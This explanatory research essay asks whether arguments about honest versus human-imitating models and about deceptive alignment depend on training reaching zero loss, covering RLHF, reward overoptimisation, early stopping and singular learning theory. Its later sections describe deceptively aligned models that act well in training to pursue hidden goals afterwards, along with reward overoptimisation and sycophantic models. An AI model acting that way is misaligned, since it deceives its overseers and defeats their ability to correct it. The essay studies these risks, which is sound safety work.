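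The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. If an honest answer and a human-imitating answer to the same question earn the same reward, a converged run leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from fine-tuning. If the honest answer earns slightly less, its relative probability falls, but not to zero. Describing training as a filter that keeps only models with maximal reward leaves out both results.

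### When a higher reward means worse answers

The penalty also protects against errors in the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues studied what happens when training pushes too hard for a high score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models to imitate its choices, optimised answers against those imitations, and scored the answers with the gold model. The gold model's score rose at first, but eventually fell as the answers became better suited to the imitation.

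If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *c* ln *d*),

where *a* and *c* depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln *d* = *a*/*c* − 1, and the score is back where it started at ln *d* = *a*/*c*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats. By 148 nats, all the improvement is gone. Whatever the constants, the second divergence is *e*², or about 7.4, times the first.

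*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the rise and fall, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the pattern depends on the amount of preference data.

The same thing happens without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model directly on pairs of answers. Step 2 of the derivation above expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so developers can substitute that expression into the reward model's loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that Gao's formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

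Zero loss would be a particularly bad target for DPO. If each pair appears with only one label, the loss approaches zero only as the preferred answer becomes infinitely more likely than the rejected one. This is true for any value of *β*, so a perfect fit would remove the limit that *β* is supposed to place on how far the model moves from the reference model. Olmo 3's developers made one pass through their preference pairs and chose the size of the dataset carefully, because they found early stopping important for good results.

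### Why solved and unsolved prompts stop teaching the model

For tasks such as mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that tasks of this kind were chosen for the Mellum 2 language models to avoid needing a reward model, whose errors could dominate the gradient. When the check is reliable, a higher reward means more correct answers, so there is less reason to stop training early.

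In a popular family of methods that includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The training program gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group, and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

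If a model attempts each prompt 16 times, a prompt that it solves half the time almost always gives a mixed group, with both successes and failures. At a success rate of 99%, only 15% of groups are mixed, and at 99.9% only 1.6% are. The figures are the same for success rates of 1% and 0.1%.

Supervised training treats hard examples very differently. Take the earlier classifier with a single weight, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the correct answer. The cross-entropy loss has a slope of size 1 − *p*, while the average reward has a slope of *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.001, the slopes are 0.999 and 0.001. Supervised training pushes hardest on the examples that the model gets most wrong, whereas reinforcement learning barely changes the model's behaviour on them. Near *p* = 1 the two slopes are almost equal, and progress slows down in the same way. (GRPO usually also divides the advantages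 by the group's standard deviation. This gives rare successes more weight, but a group without any successes still gives no gradient.)

Researchers have to design their tasks around this. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model had to find its way out of a room. The original game allowed 20 steps, enough for every attempt to succeed, so the researchers reduced the limit to between four and seven.

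Developers also remove prompts that no longer help. Olmo 3's training program discards groups of responses that all received the same reward and replaces them to keep each batch full. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently drop any prompt that the model has solved at least 90% of the time. This improved the final results on held-out problems, but the model may still fail a prompt one time in ten when training on it stops.

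### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance on mathematics problems improves with compute. They fitted the success rate *R* on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve,

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 2, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times *C*mid and 99% at ten times *C*mid.

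With the best method tested, a model with 8 billion parameters had a ceiling of about 0.61, so the curve predicts that it would fail on almost 40% of attempts even after unlimited training. A mathematics problem normally has a correct answer that a better model could find, so these failures differ from the irreducible loss in text prediction. The ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling.

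The ceiling is an extrapolation beyond the range that Khatri and colleagues could test, but when they fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the second half closely followed the prediction.

Most runs never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually appears only late in training, far beyond most projects' budgets. Before then, each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the success rate. This trend must eventually end because a success rate cannot exceed 1, but a run that ends while it still holds has not converged.

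### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can reach almost maximal reward in training if the dataset is small enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single mathematics problem. The model's score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

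In another run, Wang and colleagues trained the model on an algebra problem about the force of wind on a sail. The model was already solving it almost every time by step 100, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. In the first run, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after training accuracy had levelled off. They call this continued improvement post-saturation generalisation.

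After about 1,400 steps and more than a million attempts at the sail problem, the model's reasoning on it turned into a mixture of correct calculation and unreadable text in several languages. On the test problems, its reasoning remained readable and its accuracy stayed high.

It is not obvious why training still has an effect once the model almost always succeeds. Wang and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the part of the loss that rewards better-than-average attempts. Weight decay did not explain the improvement, which distinguishes it from grokking. Rare failures may be enough to keep this part of the loss active. Each training step used 128 groups of eight attempts, so at a success rate of 99.9%, about one group per step would still contain a failure. The method divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, so a single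 failure among eight attempts has an advantage of about −2.6, however rare failures have become. A separate term in the loss that encourages varied answers also helped.

Some of the gains came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, so its mathematics improved less than the scores suggest. The training answer to the sail problem, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The correct value is about 12.7, which the model already gave in 58% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. The model's mathematics still improved, even though reinforcement learning taught it to prefer the less accurate answer.

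The experiment shows that two models with nearly the same training reward can differ in ability, much as two classifiers with negligible loss can. But Wang and colleagues saw no such late improvement when they trained on all 1,209 problems. Training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test scores stopped improving significantly after about 1,000 and began to fall before training accuracy levelled off.

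### Why reinforcement learning runs end

Olmo 3's longest reinforcement learning run ended because the developers ran out of compute. They first released the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, they then resumed the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The model gained more than 5 points on a mathematics competition and more than 20 on a test of following precise instructions. They stopped at 2,300 steps, when performance had still not fully levelled off, according to the technical report.

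Other runs end because further training makes the model worse. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on 363 long computer tasks. A second pass through the tasks did not help, and a third made performance worse. The model's choices became less varied, and its reward fell even on the training tasks, where ordinary overfitting would have raised it. The run was therefore moving away from maximal reward when it ended.

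Developers also use far more compute for this stage than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for o3 as for its earlier reasoning model, o1. More compute brings a run closer to its ceiling if the tasks stay the same. But developers can also use it to train on harder tasks, where the model starts with a lower success rate and has more room to improve.

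## What changes if the loss is small but not zero?

Hubinger's comparison of the honest and human-imitating models in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* also works without zero loss if we include each model's loss in the calculation. If a model needs *K* bits to describe and has an average loss of *L* bits on *n* examples, the simplicity prior contributes a factor of 2^−*K* and the fit to the data a factor of 2^−*nL*. The posterior probability is therefore proportional to 2^−(*K* + *nL*), and the most probable model has the smallest *K* + *nL*.

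A model therefore beats another if it saves more bits in complexity than *n* times its extra loss per example. Only the difference in loss matters, so two models with equal loss compare the same way whether or not that loss is zero.

Whether a difference in loss is small enough to ignore depends on the amount of data. In Christiano's illustration, the human-imitating model is 9,000 bits simpler than the honest one. On 13,000 examples, about the number of prompts OpenAI used to fine-tune InstructGPT, the honest model would need a loss 0.69 bits lower per example to make up for this. Over 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text, it would need an advantage of only 0.0000000006 bits per token, which is too small to measure.

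The rule is an idealisation, because gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights instead of comparing every possible model. Bayes' rule also counts each example once, but developers may train on the same example many times.

### How much mistaken labels cost the honest model

Suppose the training data are a million yes-or-no questions, and 0.1% of the labels contain human errors that the human-imitating model predicts and the honest model does not. The human-imitating model predicts every label with certainty, so its loss is zero. The honest model disagrees with 1,000 labels. Its loss would be infinite if it were completely certain of its answers, so it does best by giving each one a probability of 99.9%. It loses 0.00144 bits on each of the 999,000 labels it agrees with and 9.97 bits on each of the other 1,000, for a total of about 11,400 bits.

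That is more than the 10,000 bits that Christiano uses as the total extra complexity of honest answering. Even if his first step recovered all 10,000 and made the two models equally complex, the honest model would still be 11,400 bits behind. His second step should put it ahead, but in his example only by 1,000 bits, which would make up for about 65 predictable errors in a million questions.

More data of the same quality would shrink the honest model's lead. At an error rate of 0.1%, the model loses 0.0114 bits per question, so a 1,000-bit lead would be gone after about 88,000 questions.

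Still, the honest model does better under this rule than under the zero-loss assumption, because each error penalizes it by about 11 bits instead of ruling it out.

Errors that neither model can predict do much less harm. Suppose people also press the wrong button on a random 1% of the questions. Both models then lose at least 0.08 bits per question, but this shared loss cancels when we compare them. The honest model's extra loss from the predictable errors falls from 11,400 bits to about 6,400. Because of the random errors, it already gives its answers a probability of only about 99%, so each predictable error adds less to its loss.

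### Bad models that zero loss would have excluded

Allowing some loss also lets back in models that a developer would want to exclude. For instance, Hubinger's attack with a world model that leaves out some complicated event can work at zero loss only if the event is missing from the dataset. If some loss is allowed, the attack can work even when the dataset includes the event.

Suppose that 0.01% of the million questions are about scenes where someone has tampered with a camera, and that a model assumes nobody ever does this. It gets all 100 of these questions wrong. If its confidence matches its error rate, it loses about 1,500 bits in total. If leaving out tampering makes it 5,000 bits simpler, it beats an otherwise identical model that answers every question correctly. (It would lose even less if it could recognise the difficult questions. Answering "50%" to each of them would cost only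 100 bits.)

The accurate model would win if there were more than about 3.4 million questions in the same proportions. It would also win if tampering affected 0.1% of the million questions, because the other model would then lose 11,400 bits. Developers could therefore exclude the other model by adding questions about tampering, but only if they had thought of tampering. The average loss doesn't give a question extra weight when a wrong answer would be dangerous.

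A small but nonzero loss still rules out many bad models. Christiano's second step uses a larger dataset to rule out a head that predicts the simple labelling process. He suggests that the cases where the simple process goes wrong should number about a tenth of the small dataset. If the small dataset has a million questions, a head that gets those 100,000 cases wrong loses about 480,000 bits. No saving in his illustration comes close to that, so this part of his argument doesn't need a perfect fit.

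### A complexity cost that grows with the data

The rule so far gives each model a fixed description length. But a neural network can usually behave in nearly the same way with many different settings of its weights, so it makes sense to compare whole regions of settings. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, does this for Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to AI alignment. For a region whose best setting has a loss of *L* nats per example, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

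*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*.

A region's posterior probability is proportional to *e*^−*F*, where *F* is its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The learning coefficient, *λ*, measures complexity and is low if many nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains where the logarithm comes from. In the simplest case, the loss is shaped like a bowl around a single best setting. After *n* examples, the data narrow each weight to a range about 1/√*n* wide. Each weight therefore reduces the region's share of the prior by a factor of roughly √*n*, which adds ½ ln *n* to the free energy, so a network with *d* weights would have *λ* = *d*/2. With a million examples, each weight adds 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits.

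Large networks have a lower *λ* because some changes to their weights don't change the loss. Levine's example is a loss of *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. For a loss of *a*² + *b*², the figure is 0.008%. *λ* is ½ for the first loss and 1 for the second, although both have two weights.

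Now suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.01 nats and *λ* = 100, while a complex solution has zero loss and *λ* = 1,000. Their free energies, in nats, are:

| Examples | Simple, loss 0.01 | Complex, loss 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,021 | 9,210 |
| 100,000 | 2,151 | 11,513 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,382 | 13,816 |
| 10,000,000 | 101,612 | 16,118 |

The two are equal when *n*/ln *n* = 90,000, or at about 1.26 million examples. With less data, the imperfect solution is more probable. Near the crossover, another thousand examples change the odds by a factor of about ten thousand.

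The formula also implies that when two regions fit equally well, more data increasingly favour the simpler one. The odds in its favour grow as *n* raised to the difference in *λ*, so if that difference is 1, going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the odds by a thousand. In Hubinger's comparison, by contrast, more data make no difference to two models that both fit perfectly. *Patterning* (2026) uses the learning coefficient in this way to work out which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours.

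Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where a misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rough substitute could be much simpler. Even if the aligned solution alone has the lowest loss, training on a finite dataset may favour the substitute.

They cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others as evidence that something similar happens in real training. The experiment trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve linear regression problems given in their input. The networks first moved towards a general solution with a lower estimated *λ*, then ended at a more complex solution that memorised the training problems. Training for more steps seemed to act like giving a Bayesian learner more data. In this experiment, though, the simpler, earlier solution was also the one that generalised.

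### Doubts about singular learning theory

A low learning coefficient does not guarantee simple behaviour. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a system with 15 parameters that fits polynomials to a single data point. Its parameters are arranged so that a complicated curve has more redundant settings than a simpler curve that fits equally well, and the theory therefore favours the complicated one. A commenter replied that the coefficient measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, and was never meant to measure complexity in an absolute sense.

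According to the criticism, low *λ* probably does go with simple functions in real neural networks, but this link is what needs explaining, and the theory leaves it out because it abstracts away from how weights determine behaviour. Another objection is that the results assume unlimited data and a very smooth loss.

*My impression of singular learning theory* derives a similar bias towards simplicity by counting the settings of a network's weights. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the number of settings is finite. If one in 1,024 of them computes some function, that function has a complexity of 10 bits. This is the earlier bits rule, with a definition of complexity suited to neural networks. The post expresses doubt that the limit of infinite data adds any useful predictions about real networks.

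A commenter on the post gave a reason why the extra detail could matter when training is incomplete. In the earlier example, where the loss is *a*²*b*², the settings (0, 1) and (0, 0) both have zero loss and compute the same function. But if training stops slightly short of them, at (0.1, 1) or (0.1, 0.1), the loss is 0.01 or 0.0001 respectively. A theory that predicts which setting training approaches therefore provides some information even about a run that stops before reaching it.

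Levine says it is still an open problem whether gradient descent favours the same regions as Bayesian learning. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference takes too much computation to be practical, but that gradient descent with added noise drifts towards settings with more redundancy. Even the critic in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling.

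### What gradient descent learns first

We can also study unfinished training directly, without Bayes' rule. Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying two inputs by two weights and adding the results. The first input is always 1 or −1. The second is 0 in 99% of examples and 1 or −1 in the rest. All signs are random, and both weights should be 1. Half the average squared error is then

½(1 − *w*₁)² + ½ × 0.01(1 − *w*₂)².

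Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight moves towards 1 at a speed proportional to its remaining error. The speed is a hundred times lower for the second weight, because only 1% of the examples provide any information about it. If both weights start at zero, then at time *t* their errors are *e*^−*t* and *e*^−0.01*t*:

| Time | Common pattern learned | Rare pattern learned | Loss remaining |
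|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.00004% |

At time 5, training has removed 99% of the loss, but the model has hardly begun to learn the rare pattern. Anyone who judged the model by its average loss would think training was almost finished.

Stopping early has nearly the same effect as ridge regression, which adds a penalty of *c* times the sum of the squared weights. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compare the two in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. If *s* is the strength of a pattern in the data (1 for the common pattern in the example and 0.01 for the rare one), gradient descent learns a share 1 − *e*^−*st* of it by time *t*, while ridge regression learns *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *c* = 1/*t*, both learn strong patterns almost fully and weak ones very little. Ridge regression with *c* = 0.01,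 which corresponds to stopping at time 100, learns 99% of the common pattern and 50% of the rare one.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with this choice of *c*, the expected squared error of the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge regression. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that early stopping is exactly equivalent to ridge regression if the penalty can differ for each pattern.

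Stopping a linear model early is much like using ridge regression, which in Bayesian terms finds the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. A larger ridge penalty means a narrower prior, so stopping early is much like giving the model a stronger prior. But this prior favours small weights, and a model with small weights need not have a short description or be honest.

Early stopping helps when the labels are noisy because weak patterns are the hardest to estimate. In the example, label noise produces a hundred times as much variance in the second weight as in the first once training is complete. Stopping early keeps the model from learning a rare pattern that is only noise, but it also misses one that is real.

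In deeper networks the differences can be sharper. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for networks of stacked linear layers. With two layers and small, balanced starting weights, the learned amount *a* of a pattern with strength *s* changes at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *a*). It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off. The network learns the strongest patterns first, so the loss can fall in steps separated by long flat stretches.

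For example, suppose two patterns have strengths *s* of 1 and 0.1, and the amount learned of each, *a*, starts at 0.001 and grows at speed 2*a*(*s* − *a*). The first is half learned at time 3.5 and the second at time 23. At time 10, the first is complete, the second is 7% learned, and the loss has levelled off at less than 1% of its starting value. A rule that stops training when the loss stops improving could easily end the run there. Researchers have proved that some nonlinear networks also learn in stages, but Levine considers describing the networks people use in practice equally exactly an open problem.

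### How soon a model copies its supervisor's mistakes

For the honest model, the practical question is whether training teaches honest answers before it teaches human mistakes. In a related experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker one and tested it against the true answers. The aim was to measure how much of the performance gap it recovered between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with true labels and 70% with weak labels, training on weak labels has recovered half the gap.

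The strong models usually beat their supervisors, but they also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. When trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, strong models with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the first pass through the data. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning the general pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual examples.

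Stopping training at the best point, as judged by the true answers, recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task. On a set of language tasks, it recovered about 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than choosing the stopping point with the weak labels. The researchers call using the true answers cheating, because nobody has them in the situation they want to prepare for. A developer whose validation set has the same kind of mistakes as the training labels will tend to stop too late, since copying those mistakes also lowers the validation loss.

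"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a loss term that rewards the strong model for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this term raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, where the gap is between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. In a few of the most successful cases, the model matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on. A filter that kept only models that fit their training labels perfectly would have rejected these models.

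The researchers expect that, with infinite data, simple fine-tuning would make the model imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. This matches the bits rule, under which predictable errors eventually outweigh any fixed advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

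More encouragingly, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even without early stopping, though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited. Human mistakes could be easier to copy because pretraining text contains so many of them.

### When stopping early helps the honest model

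Early stopping helps if the model learns to answer honestly faster than it learns the mistakes in the labels. This is more likely if the mistakes are rare or hard to predict, and if pretraining has already given the model most of what it needs to answer honestly, so that fine-tuning has to change little. In the two-weight model, a pattern of mistakes that affects 0.1% of examples takes a thousand times as long to learn as a pattern that affects all of them, so a developer would have plenty of time to stop in between.

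Several theoretical results describe such a window. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in one simplified setting with plenty of data, the strong model at some point in training fits every correctly labelled example while its overall training loss is still large. In that analysis, the strong model can also beat its supervisor without early stopping. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds early improvement followed by a plateau that depends on the supervisor's noise. The improvement requires pretraining data that contain a detectable signal relevant to the task.

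But there may be no single best time to stop. In the model studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student learns different parts of the task at different speeds, so the best stopping time for one part can be wrong for another. An honest model might need only brief training to report what is in a room, but much longer training to explain why someone sent a payment. By then it could have learned to repeat people's mistakes about the room. And if the teacher lacks the capacity to represent part of the task, no stopping time gives the student more than a limited improvement.

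Early stopping makes the outcome worse if honest answering takes longer to learn than imitating humans. If a model already predicts people for its main task, gradient descent may reuse that predictor before it finds honest answering, and a short run will then end with the human-imitating model. Christiano's figures of 10,000 and 1,000 bits don't settle which is learned first, because a longer description doesn't always take longer to learn.

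Early stopping also hurts if only a few examples distinguish honest answers from human ones. Suppose developers correct the human answers in 0.01% of the training data, because careful checking is expensive. In the two-weight model, learning from these corrections takes 10,000 times as long as learning from a pattern found in every example. If training stopped once the average loss looked low, the model would have learned almost none of the corrections. To avoid this, developers could train on the corrected examples more often than on the rest, and use a separate set of corrected examples to decide when to stop.

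## Do arguments for deceptive alignment need zero loss?

The standard arguments for expecting deceptive alignment start by assuming that training succeeds completely. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Mark Xu supposes that training in the limit reaches zero loss and ends there. He also assumes that any sufficiently powerful model is an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some goal.

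Xu compares the model to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating pop rocks, a sweet the school forbids. If the student keeps eating them, the punishments will gradually remove the craving. A smarter student would behave perfectly, graduate early and then eat pop rocks for life.

### Three kinds of perfect model

Xu sorts models that optimise for the training objective by their reasons for doing so. An internally aligned model has the objective itself as its goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to the objective, such as doing whatever its instructions mean, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that involves. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal, and optimises for the objective during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards.

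Xu credits Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, with an analogy in which the Christian God is looking for people who do what he wants. Jesus wants the same things as God, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal wants to go to heaven.

The counting argument compares the number of models of each kind. Very few goals match the training objective exactly, and few pointers to that objective identify it reliably, but almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well in training. Xu concludes that a model drawn at random from all those that perform perfectly in training would probably be deceptive.

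Xu also follows training step by step, because gradient descent doesn't draw models at random. Suppose developers train a model to imitate what people would say, and it learns the goal of saying things that people find reasonable. If the two goals agree in 99% of cases, Xu estimates that a small correction to the model's goal helps 99% less than it would have at the start, so the last corrections come slowly. Pointers have the same problem. If a model should protect swans but its goal points only to white ones, training can't correct the goal until a black swan appears.

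Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, because this also lowers the loss. A model that predicts text will have to predict some text about gradient descent. Xu argues that once the model understands it is in training, most imperfect goals give it a reason to deceive. He compares the developers to people raising an alien baby that will probably grow up before they can teach it human values.

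### What the zero-loss assumption adds

Zero loss matters most at the start of Xu's argument, where it reduces the candidate models to three kinds. It excludes models that have a slightly wrong goal, simply pursue it in training, and occasionally make mistakes. There could be many such models, because a goal can be slightly wrong in many ways. If training can end with one of them, deceptive models could outnumber aligned ones and still be an unlikely result.

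Once those models are excluded, comparing the remaining three requires only that they perform equally well, not that they reach zero loss. The same is true of comparing the honest and human-imitating models.

The claim about the last 1% doesn't need zero loss either, since it describes how training slows down while the loss is still positive. In the earlier two-weight model, a pattern found in 1% of examples likewise took a hundred times as long to learn as one found in all of them. But slow correction leads to deception only if training continues for long enough. Suppose a model's goal improves at the speeds in that example, and at time 50 the model works out that it is in training:

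- If the run stops at time 20, training has removed more than 99% of the loss. The model has learned only 18% of the rare pattern, so its goal is still wrong in unusual cases, but it has not begun to deceive anyone.
- If the run is due to continue to time 500, that would be long enough to correct the goal almost completely. But the model reaches time 50 with only 39% of the rare pattern learned. On Xu's account it then starts to behave perfectly for its own reasons, which leaves gradient descent no mistakes to correct.

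In Xu's own toy model, deception also starts before the loss reaches zero. The toy model tracks the alignment of the model being trained, its pointer to the objective, its knowledge of its environment and its power, all of which rise with diminishing returns. Deception begins at step 125, well before the pointer is good enough for corrigible alignment and before the model is powerful enough to reach zero loss. This part of the argument needs the zero-loss assumption only to ensure that training doesn't stop too early.

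A commenter raised a different objection, that models don't start out with long-term goals. Unless a model is already deceptive, caring about the future doesn't improve its performance in training and may harm it. Xu had suggested that such goals might arise because they are simpler. For example, "eat apples" is simpler than "eat apples in this episode but not in others". This claim is about inductive bias and could be true or false at any level of loss.

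### Hubinger's stronger assumption

Evan Hubinger gave a more detailed account in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He suggests that gradient descent makes the model's goal long-term because the change immediately improves performance. By this stage in his account, the model understands what its developers want, but its goal doesn't fully match it. If the goal changes from getting gold coins now to getting them forever, the model has a reason to use everything it knows about its developers' wishes to look good in training. Making the goal long-term takes one short step, whereas correcting it directly would take many small ones.

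If a model's original goal is already right in 99% of cases, becoming deceptive can improve its behavior only in the remaining 1%. This step in the argument therefore requires training to respond to small gains, but not to reach zero loss.

Hubinger nevertheless assumes more about performance than Xu does. He compares the same three kinds of model, but assumes that all of them perform perfectly "even in the limit of adversarial training", where developers keep adding situations that would expose a wrong goal. He mentions an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and developers could expose the error by moving the coin. He thinks it is reasonable to expect future training environments to be so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Perfect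 performance under such training is a stronger condition than zero loss on a fixed dataset, which might never include a moved coin.

He then considers two views of inductive bias. Under the first, the result depends heavily on the path that training takes. As evidence, he cites copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned on the same data but generalised very differently. The quick route to deception matters most under this view. Under the second, which Hubinger thought slightly more likely, similar training runs all reach much the same simple solution, as grokking suggests.

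If simplicity determines which model training produces, Hubinger expects a deceptive one whenever the training objective is complicated. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same machinery for pursuing goals. An internally aligned model also needs a full description of the objective, while a deceptive one needs only a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. But the deceptive model is slower, because it has to work out each time that it should act as if it were aligned.

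Computation used for deception isn't available for the task, which makes it harder to assume that the models perform equally well. Xu thinks a model could make this extra computation negligible by checking only once every hundred episodes for a rare sign that training is over, such as someone having factored a famous large number. However, under the earlier rule that weighs complexity against total loss, any fixed extra loss per example outweighs any difference in complexity once there is enough data. Very strict selection for low loss could therefore count against deception, unless the model has computation to spare.

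Hubinger also guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective that a model might easily acquire as a goal. He was more worried about fine-tuning for something complex, such as human approval. On this view, most of the risk comes from post-training, where developers often stop well before the model reaches maximal reward.

### Turner's objection and Hubinger's reply

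In 2023, Alex Turner objected that alignment researchers often expect too much from low loss. He described a common way of reasoning:

1. Imagine an algorithm that a model might learn, such as a collection of rules of thumb for predicting text.
2. Think of another algorithm that would do better, such as working out from scratch which prediction would minimise the loss.
3. Conclude that gradient descent has an incentive to choose the better one.

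Turner saw no good reason to accept the third step and gave early stopping as one counterexample. If developers end training to save compute, they don't wait for the algorithm with the lowest loss.

His other counterexample was distillation, in which a small network learns from the output probabilities of a larger one. Turner pointed out that the small network reaches a substantially lower loss this way than when it trains on the original labels until it converges. Ordinary training can therefore converge without reaching the lowest loss that the network can achieve. Turner added that theory was too imprecise to supply the missing guarantee. As far as he knew, the best theoretical bound on a network's error on handwritten digits was 2.7% in a case where the actual error was 2%.

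Hubinger replied that training pushes strongly for good performance but not for models that think about how to perform well, since an aligned model can do well without thinking about training. He then gave the defence described earlier, which is to hold performance fixed at the level one expects of powerful future models and ask which model inductive bias favours at that level.

Hubinger then thought the important question was whether gradient descent could more easily produce deceptive models or sycophantic ones, which aim to please their overseers but have no ulterior motive. Both have to work out what training rewards. A sycophantic model needs built-in pointers to the relevant facts, whereas a deceptive one can deduce from its long-term goal that those facts matter. He expected both to require a lot of reasoning, because the tasks that matter are too hard to do well by rules of thumb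 and too varied to memorise.

Turner at first found this more reasonable, but said that hardly anyone argued so carefully. He accused people of relying on the claim that training will select deceptive models if they get a lower loss. When defending their view, he said, they retreated to a weaker claim, that loss and inductive bias together provide some evidence about what training produces. Hubinger answered that he was responsible only for his own claims. Turner later rejected the weaker claim too, saying that nobody knows it to be true. When another participant insisted that training obviously selects for low loss, Turner asked what that predicts beyond each update reducing the loss locally.

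Early stopping and distillation are good evidence against assuming that training finds the lowest possible loss. They don't refute Hubinger's approach, because he can set the level of performance to whatever training achieves. His method then depends entirely on knowing the inductive bias. If "inductive bias" just means whatever leads training to produce one model rather than another, the method is correct but yields no predictions. It does yield predictions if the term means a bias toward models with short descriptions, but someone would have to show that gradient descent has that bias.

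### Carlsmith's idea of slack

In *On "slack" in training*, part of his 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the strength of this pressure as variable. By "slack" he means how far short of maximal reward training allows a model to fall. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only sometimes need to make money.

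Slack differs from loss because it is measured against the reward a model could get "given its capabilities". A small language model may have a high loss even if it uses all its ability to predict. A much better model may have a lower loss and still use some of its ability for other aims. Training could therefore have little slack at a loss far from zero. Carlsmith admits that he can't make the idea much more precise, and that it may turn out to be misleading.

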